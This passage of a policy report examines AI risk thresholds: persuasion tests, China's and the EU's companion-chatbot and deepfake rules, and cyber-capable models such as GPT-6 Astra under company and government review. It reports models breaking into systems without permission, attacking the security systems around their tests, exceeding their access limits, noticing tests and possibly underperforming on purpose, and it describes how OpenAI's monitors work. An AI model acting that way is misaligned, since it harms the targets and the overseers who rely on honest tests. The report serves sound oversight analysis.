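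Under one hypothetical threshold for savings, a model tuned for persuasion would qualify if it got at least 7% of adults to put a small sum of their own money into a poor investment, when trained salespeople get 5%, and if most of those adults still defended the choice a month later. Participants would agree to join a study of financial advice, and the researchers would refund any losses and explain the purpose afterwards. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 7%, which is fewer in total than took part in the 2026 experiments.

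The developer would then have to relate the result to a severity threshold. If ten million people used the model for financial advice and an extra two percent of them (200,000 people) each lost $5,000, the total would be $1 billion. That equals the amount in California's law but is far below OpenAI's threshold. Critics could challenge each figure separately, as they could with a numerical risk tolerance for biological weapons.

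Choosing the level would still be difficult. If the comparison were with a professional, the AI in the 2026 experiments would already have passed it in text chat, for both opinions and donations. OpenAI's old Critical level was much higher, requiring a model to convince almost anyone. An AI that persuades 48% of its opponents is well short of that, but a campaign could do a lot of damage without reaching it.

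Whoever sets a threshold would also have to specify what the developer must do when a model reaches it. Refusing all political conversation would deprive users of a useful source of information. A milder option is to limit replies to human length and speed, which reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. But even with those limits, the AI matched coached champions at a tiny fraction of their cost, so a developer would still need to watch for accounts that use it on a large scale.

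## Rules on synthetic media and companion chatbots in China and the EU

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published a manipulation test score that would lead it to hold back a model. China and the EU already regulate some AI manipulation by law, without measuring how persuasive a model is. China requires providers of certain services to do their own safety assessments and report to the state. The EU mostly bans particular practices and fines companies that engage in them.

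### Fraud, sexual images and dependence

In impersonation fraud, a criminal uses recordings of someone to clone their voice or face, then contacts a person who trusts them. AI makes the imitation cheap and possible in real time. In March 2025, according to the Singapore police, a finance director transferred about US$499,000 after a video call with what looked like the company's senior executives. The police recovered the money with help from Hong Kong, so this kind of harm is sometimes reversible if a bank acts within days.

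Making sexual images of real people used to require some skill with editing software, but a user can now upload an ordinary photograph and type a sentence. Once other people have copied an image, nobody can reliably recall it. In early January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Euronews (2026), and dozens of them involved children.

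Emotional dependence can develop without any criminal misuse. A company designs a chatbot to keep people talking, and a lonely user may come to prefer it to other people and gradually withdraw from them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own analysis that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time. Such attachment is not always harmful. The worst cases are alleged in lawsuits against OpenAI and the companion-chatbot company Character.AI. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that the plaintiffs blame chatbots for dangerous dependence and, in extreme cases, suicide. Those claims are hard to prove because a court has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life.

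These harms happen to one person at a time, so they would rarely reach California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A review trigger for them needs a different basis.

### China's filings and the deep-synthesis rules

China's older rules apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The phrase covers forums, chat rooms, livestreams and anything else that gives the public a place to speak or could move many people to act. A provider of such a service has three main duties:

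1. *Security assessment.* Before launching a new product or feature of this kind, the provider assesses its security under national rules.
2. *Algorithm filing.* Within 10 working days of launch, the provider submits the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment report. The authority then has 30 working days to register the filing or reject it with reasons, according to the advisory firm Asia Growth Partners.
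3. *Deep-synthesis duties.* Since January 2023, providers of software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video have had to label output that could mislead people. If the software edits faces or voices, they must also prompt users to obtain the consent of the person shown or heard.

The law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that the filing duty extends to companies that supply the technology behind a deep-synthesis service. Regulators can therefore reach the maker of a voice-cloning model as well as the app that sells access to it. The rules work better against careless companies than against criminals, because a fraudster will ignore a prompt about consent and can remove a label.

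In practice, companies wait for the regulator to register their models before they offer chatbots to the Chinese public, even though the formal requirement is a filing after launch rather than a licence.

### The rules on human-like interaction

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued more specific rules, the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains a full Japanese translation. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer sustained emotional interaction. Customer-service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they offer that kind of interaction.

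The final text keeps the user thresholds from the December 2025 draft. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office when any of these things happens:

- it launches a human-like service or adds related functions
- new technology causes a major change in the service
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users
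- there is a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest
- national regulators specify another case.

Provincial and national cyberspace offices can also order an assessment. Commenting on the draft, Han Kun (2025) noted that launches and user numbers are easy to judge, while a "major change" or an effect on national security is open to interpretation. The final version also leaves both undefined.

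The provider assesses itself. It must examine its safety measures, how it handled its training data, and how it recognises and helps users in a crisis. It must also examine the number and ages of its users, how long they spend on the service, how it protects minors and older people, how it handles complaints, and whether it has fixed any serious risks already found. A service that has not yet opened has no usage times or complaints, so its first report has to rely largely on plans.

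The provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year. It can order a provider to redo an assessment that was not done properly, and can inspect the company on site. The Measures do not require a provider to wait for approval of its report. App stores are closer to gatekeepers, because they must check whether an app has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove one that breaks the rules.

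A provider that finds a serious safety risk must restrict functions or stop serving users. Authorities can suspend new registrations while a company corrects a violation, and can shut down the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. That fine is trivial for a large company, so the power to suspend the service matters much more.

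Besides requiring assessments, the Measures regulate the service itself. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They may not keep users talking when they want to leave, or flatter them excessively in ways that induce dependence and damage their real relationships. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users how much time they have spent. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and call a guardian or emergency contact.

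The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, would have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. The final text drops the ban and encourages companionship for older people, with warnings about the risks. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for someone who lives alone, though a chatbot in the voice of a dead spouse could be very hard to give up.

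Legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable people too narrowly. The special protections are for minors and older people, but the scholars would also consider users' mental condition. A recently bereaved 40-year-old may be at more risk than a healthy 70-year-old.

### What ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew

The companies behind the largest Chinese chatbots removed their companion features before the Measures took effect on 15 July. ByteDance closed the feature that let users create and chat with their own characters on Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Alibaba disabled human-like and user-created agents in Qwen on 10 July and other agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had made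 a similar change to Yuanbao in June. The most popular characters on such platforms included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop stars.

No published order required these withdrawals. ByteDance told Doubao users that it was making product adjustments and directed them to a separate companion app. By moving companions out of its main chatbot, ByteDance may be trying to keep that chatbot outside the Measures, which exempt general assistants. This could be good, since the smaller app would get closer scrutiny. But it also makes the withdrawals weak evidence of how much companion use has fallen.

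The change hurt the people the rules were meant to protect. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that Doubao users would lose access to the related data on 15 October, and that Tencent's users protested over lost chat histories. A sudden closure is hardest on the most attached users, but the Measures set no minimum notice period. They require only that a provider give notice before closing a service, or announce the closure promptly if notice is impossible.

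### The EU's bans and labels

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025. Under the wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority must establish that the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must also establish that these techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. Finally, it must establish that the person then makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

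A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Commission's guidance gives the example of AI toys designed to encourage potentially harmful behaviour in children, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the bans mean.

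Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and that providers put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

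Labels help against some deception but do little for the other two harms. A woman in a fake nude is humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake. Han Kun (2026) expects users to be much less likely to become dependent when they know they are talking to a machine. That seems optimistic, since someone who designs a virtual boyfriend from a few text prompts already knows it is a machine.

The Grok images exposed this gap. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and X restricted the feature, but members of the European Parliament wanted to ban the tools themselves. Parliament added the bans to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members behind the bans, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. Negotiators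 agreed on a text on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the bans took effect on 2 December.

The EU's bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the law if it intends the system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that adequate measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

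Unlike the ban on manipulation, the new bans do not require proof that a particular victim suffered significant harm. An authority can act if it tests a system and finds that it undresses people in images on request. The new bans are therefore close to a capability threshold combined with a duty to have safeguards, although no one has to submit test results before release.

The definition is narrower than the range of images in the scandal that led to it. One of the best-known Grok images showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The preamble excludes partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts, so the ban would probably not cover that picture. Legislators had to limit the ban to protect swimwear advertising and satire, but an unknown share of the 6,700 images an hour would presumably fall outside it.

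Enforcement began slowly. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to supervise the Act. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission had asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. This approach may achieve more than pursuing each site separately.

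### One companion app under both systems

A hypothetical companion app has 400,000 registered users and 80,000 monthly users, some of them teenagers. It offers romantic characters and sells extra messages. When a user says goodbye, the character pleads with them to stay.

| Event | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Self-assessment and report | No report; users must know it is an AI |
| 80,000 monthly users | No new assessment | No effect |
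| New voice feature | New assessment | No report; synthetic audio must carry marks |
| 100,000 monthly users | New assessment | No effect |
| Evidence that users are being harmed | Intervention, possible suspension | Possible breach of Article 5, with a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

China's rules require an assessment of the app at launch, well before it reaches 100,000 monthly users. An honest provider would report two violations, the romantic characters for minors and the pleading. A careless one might describe both as harmless, and the provincial office might not notice until its annual review.

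Read literally, the rules don't require an assessment of an app that opened before 15 July 2026 and has 80,000 monthly users until it adds a feature, changes substantially or receives an order. If the first assessment came at 100,000 monthly users, about 150 of them would already show heightened attachment at ChatGPT's rate, and a companion app's rate is probably much higher. A company could also delay assessment by splitting its users between two similar apps. User numbers are easy to verify, but they measure only how many people a service reaches, not how strongly it affects them.

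The user count is useful as a second trigger, though. By the time an app has 100,000 monthly users, its provider has data on complaints and usage times that didn't exist at launch, so a new assessment can check whether the original plans worked.

In the EU, Article 5 applies regardless of the number of users, so an app that seriously harms 80 people can violate it. The violation may be hard to prove, however. If a companion character's pleading leads someone to spend their savings on messages, an authority can point to a decision and a loss. The decision is much harder to identify when a user slowly stops seeing friends. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would help teenage users, but loneliness is not a listed vulnerability. An authority may act on harm that is only "reasonably likely", but without a report from the provider, it will usually hear about the app from someone who has already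 been harmed.

An assessment at launch suits companion apps better than a ban, because their harms develop slowly and the provider holds nearly all the evidence. A ban suits undressing tools because a single test shows their purpose. The EU could require a short safety report from companion apps without changing its bans.

### Safety and censorship in the same report

The main objection to copying China's method is that it also serves censorship. The Cyberspace Administration of China's deep-synthesis rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), begin by listing the promotion of "socialist core values" as an aim. The Measures on human-like interaction ban content that contradicts those values, incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", an official term for challenges to the Communist Party's account of history. Training data must conform to the same values. Companies send the agency that polices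 political speech online a single document covering both their suicide safeguards and their training data.

The objection is strongest against the older trigger, "public opinion attributes", which covers services based on their ability to spread ideas. A forum where people criticise the government therefore qualifies even if it harms nobody. The newer triggers, launch and number of users, are politically neutral. Most of the assessment's topics would also be reasonable in a democracy, and California already requires companion providers to block conversations about suicide and self-harm.

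A government could adopt the assessment without the rules on political content, but it would still face a privacy problem, because a provider can detect a suicidal user only by monitoring intimate conversations. China also requires providers to keep logs and collect users' ages and emergency contacts. The Measures restrict sharing conversations with third parties, but allow it where another law provides for it.

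Independent oversight would make abuse easier to detect. In the EU, people can ask a court to enforce the new bans, and a company can challenge a fine. The Chinese Measures don't require anyone to publish the assessments or the regulators' responses, so outsiders can't tell whether a regulator ordered changes to protect a vulnerable user or to suppress a political opinion.

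## Releases held back over cyber capability

China lets a provider launch a companion app once the provider has done its own assessment. Developers have gone further in cybersecurity, without any law requiring it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted or delayed a model because it was so good at finding software flaws, and the American and British governments both wanted to examine such models before release.

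### What a capable model adds to an attack

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about. An attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Both steps need scarce skills, so few groups can attack well-defended systems this way. A model that did both by itself would open such attacks to less skilled criminals and let a skilled group attack many targets at once. The harm would be severe if the targets were hospitals, banks or power grids. OpenAI also plans for a case with no human attacker, in which a model breaks into systems without permission, as its agents did at Hugging Face.

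Cyber capability differs from biological risk because defenders can use the same tool. A model that finds a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's maker, who can often repair it within days, so it matters a great deal who gets the model first. If only defenders have it, and each week they repair a tenth of the remaining flaws it can find, they will have repaired about 34% after four weeks and 57% after eight. Defenders lose this head start if attackers get an equally good model, and it helps less where hospitals or small firms are slow to install repairs.

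AI-assisted cyberattacks already seem to be rising. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British prime minister said the country's cyber agency had received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined. Reports can also rise because victims learn to recognise AI, and the count doesn't show that attackers used the most advanced models.

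### Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected technology companies and maintainers of widely used software so that they could find and repair flaws first. Anthropic's main evidence for restricting access was that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check few of these at the time, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

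Anthropic's scaling policy sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so the company restricted this model through a one-off decision, not because a trigger required it. The decision was sensible, and the company could make it quickly. But without a rule, nobody outside Anthropic could predict when it would lift the restriction or whether it would treat the next model the same way.

### GPT-6 Astra from August to September

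OpenAI did have a threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

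After several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI's position | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
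| 18 August | Unchanged | A significant number of Astra training and test runs; the largest planned training run |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Some small experimental runs; the large run restarts |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Astra's advanced cyber functions, except for a small group of testers |
| 3 September | Release begins with a limited set of organisations | Advanced cyber functions, as before |

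The new requirements covered isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and better protection of the model's weights. OpenAI moved safety research into the new environments first, so that this research could continue while other work waited.

OpenAI published some of the evidence for the Critical designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all made public between June and August. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it took control of a computer through a well-defended browser. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of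 a well-defended operating system.

The results are impressive but don't quite match the wording of the threshold. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts guided the model, though it may have further evidence. The company had a commercial reason not to make the designation, which delayed its product, but it might also gain some publicity from having a model too powerful to release in full. The designation looks either correct or slightly cautious.

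The case for release rested on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also monitors conversations, as it does for biology, and makes the model refuse more requests from risky accounts.

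Restricting access is a simpler protection. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Defenders outside the first group of testers would have to wait for a programme called Daybreak Blue. Because defenders need the same functions as attackers, every week of restriction leaves flaws unrepaired.

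### The instruction to halt development

The Preparedness Framework's halt clause covers cybersecurity as well as AI research. On a plain reading, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra.

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the clause or explain how the company's actions complied with it. One possible explanation is that the clause applies only to a model confirmed as Critical. Astra was only possibly Critical until 1 September, when OpenAI both confirmed the level and declared the safeguards sufficient, so there would have been no period in which the clause could stop anything.

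OpenAI could also rely on the word "specified", since the clause doesn't say that the company must finish building the safeguards. OpenAI had listed new controls by 7 August, and it then let work that met them proceed.

Either explanation leaves the clause much weaker than it looks. If the duty begins only with confirmation, a company can keep a model at "cannot rule out" while it prepares, then confirm the level once a halt would no longer disrupt its work. The large training run for future versions of Astra restarted four days before the designation. The argument about specified safeguards is better, but on 18 August OpenAI said it had been defining its stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. Some work on Astra continued during those weeks.

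A complete halt, though, would have prevented OpenAI from finding out what safeguards Astra needed, because that required running it. A better clause would take effect when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI's biological safeguards did in 2025, and would exempt safety tests in secure environments. OpenAI's partial pause came fairly close to that, so the pause was more defensible than the company's failure to explain it.

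OpenAI's clause is still firmer than most. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They also note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI now has a separate governance framework for California law, so it is uncertain whether breaking the halt clause could lead to such a fine.

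### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits on what it was allowed to access or do.

OpenAI made this decision because of a problem with alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A capability threshold alone would not have led to it, since OpenAI had already released one model at the Critical level and could presumably have released another with the same safeguards. The threshold may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI requires "a very high standard for alignment" from models with Astra's cyber abilities, which could do damage even if no user wanted them to.

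A finding that a model has reached the Critical level also normally stays valid longer than a finding that it behaves well, because its successors will usually be at least as capable but may behave worse. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and within a month it had reportedly found the successor too unreliable to release. A developer therefore has to repeat its alignment tests on every version, even when the capability level has not changed.

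### Government review in the United States

American officials were testing models by agreement long before Astra. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a Commerce Department testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the center no power to stop a release.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added a trigger for cyber capability. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe how it works:

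1. Within 60 days, government agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and decide which result crosses the threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, labels a model above the threshold a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.
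4. The developer then releases it first to "trusted partners" selected in collaboration with the government.

The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so developers can decline to take part. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days later, covers the AI that national-security agencies buy and use.

The White House says it has finished its framework for testing AI models. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes it as final. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, federal agencies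 were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

The benchmark therefore probably exists, but the public cannot tell whether the NSA has used it. Astra would have been an obvious model to test. On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing it, but the company's 1 September announcement doesn't mention a government test or the "covered" label. The release began only 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, so a full 30-day review would have had to start before that warning, though the order allows a shorter review.

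### A secret threshold and voluntary access

Keeping the tests secret is easier to justify than keeping the threshold secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train models on them, and the scores would mean little. OpenAI had to rebuild its own benchmark to avoid a similar problem. Details of the tests might also reveal which weaknesses the government knows about.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the need for classified methods but wants a public threshold. She points to export controls, which have long used published figures, such as encryption key length, so companies know when a rule applies. A public threshold for AI could describe the automated cyber capabilities that lead to a review, as OpenAI's Critical level does, while the NSA kept its test tasks secret. Developers could then plan, and outsiders could ask why a model that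 seemed to meet the threshold had not been reviewed.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the administration, arguing that there is little to hide because no one yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the order is mainly meant to give the government an early look at new capabilities, which has strategic value for both attack and defence. This account is plausible, but it also strengthens the case for an outside check, because the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government networks and may want to use some of the capabilities it is reviewing.

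The voluntary design has gaps. The review would cover only the top American models and leave out cheaper ones, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor. A developer that refuses review faces no penalty under the order, although Levi and colleagues expect it might have a harder time winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

In practice, developers may have less choice than the order suggests. De Mooy writes that in the eight weeks after the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She sees this as government by pressure, with no published criteria. If her account is right, the government already had a way to stop a model outside the review procedure. That is arguably worse for developers than licensing, because a licensing law would at least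 have to specify what a company must show and how it could appeal.

### The dispute over British access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on voluntary access. The Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release. It reversed that decision in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, so the reasons for the request and its reversal remain unclear.

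The dispute shows that this kind of review is fragile, since a single request from Washington could have cut Britain off from the models it most needed to test, even if the developers were willing to share them. Americans would also have lost a useful second opinion, because the two governments may use different tests and notice different problems.

In OpenAI's tests, models given very difficult tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. AISI found the opposite ranking in a different simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

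Both sets of results could be accurate, since the situations differed, but they make it hard to accept a general claim that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor. The British result became public more than three weeks after the release began, too late to influence customers deciding on launch day whether to use the model.

### Models that notice a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In one OpenAI training run, the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers can count only the cases they detect, so the true rate may have been higher.

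A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some findings much more than others. Astra could not have faked the exploits behind its Critical designation, because fake exploits would not have worked. A low score is less reliable, as a model might deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions. A clean alignment result is also open to doubt, because a model that recognizes a test has a reason to behave well during it. Test awareness therefore casts little doubt on the finding that Astra was dangerous, but it weakens part of the case that it was safe to release.

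More realistic tests would help, but they are expensive, and a model might learn to recognise those as well. OpenAI's other approach is to monitor models during real use and stop suspicious actions. A staged release supports this by producing evidence from ordinary work while there are still few users, but it only works if the monitors catch the first serious failure in time.

### Use inside the company before release

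Review before release comes too late for a model that causes harm during development, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The June executive order offers the government access before a wider release, but it does not require a review before a developer connects a new model to its internal tools and networks.

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI says it had mainly monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training run or other activity in which a model used tools. Its new system has detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each word or part of a word. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions for signs of data theft, attempts to defeat safeguards and similar behavior. Since 7 August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including in everyday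 work by staff.

These are substantial safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are adequate. A government review of every training run would be too slow. A more practical rule would require an outside security audit before a developer first gives tools to a model that might be at the Critical level, and would require the developer to report any escape quickly. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

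### The Commons committee's proposals

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards and notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to models before release. The committee wants to replace voluntary cooperation with law, through an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

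Ministers would set thresholds for the risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. At present, responsibility for dangerous capabilities is spread across departments. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the science department, AISI's parent department at the time, said it did not set thresholds in areas that belong to other departments.

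Before release, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. The change from Astra to GPT-6.1 would have required one if the two differed materially in capabilities or safeguards.

A new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service if its risks cannot be controlled. Separating the two bodies makes sense because AISI's researchers depend on developers' cooperation, and developers might be less willing to cooperate with researchers who could also punish them.

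If this law had been in force in August, OpenAI would have had to justify Astra's safeguards to someone other than its own managers before offering the model in Britain. The regulator could have compared OpenAI's alignment results with AISI's and delayed the British release until the company explained the difference. The regulator could not easily have stopped training in California, though. The committee acknowledges that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British ban would also do little about models whose weights are already public, so the committee wants stronger safeguards for such releases.

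Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment. They recommend setting capability thresholds before deployment and having the means to shut a system down when it could cause widespread harm that is hard to reverse.

The British government has not committed to the committee's plan. In September, before the report came out, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government came closest to replying on 30 November, when Byrne questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the hearing. Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI for good. He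 suggested that independent experts might work inside the developers' laboratories.

Byrne welcomed the principles as similar to his committee's. He also raised a problem with outside verification, saying Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A law that guarantees evaluators access would also need to specify what they may publish, or the public will see only what the developer allows.

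According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, and the government is offering to help companies with independent evaluation. Under Burnham's first principle, people must be able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong, but none of his four principles gives a regulator the power to make a developer stop.
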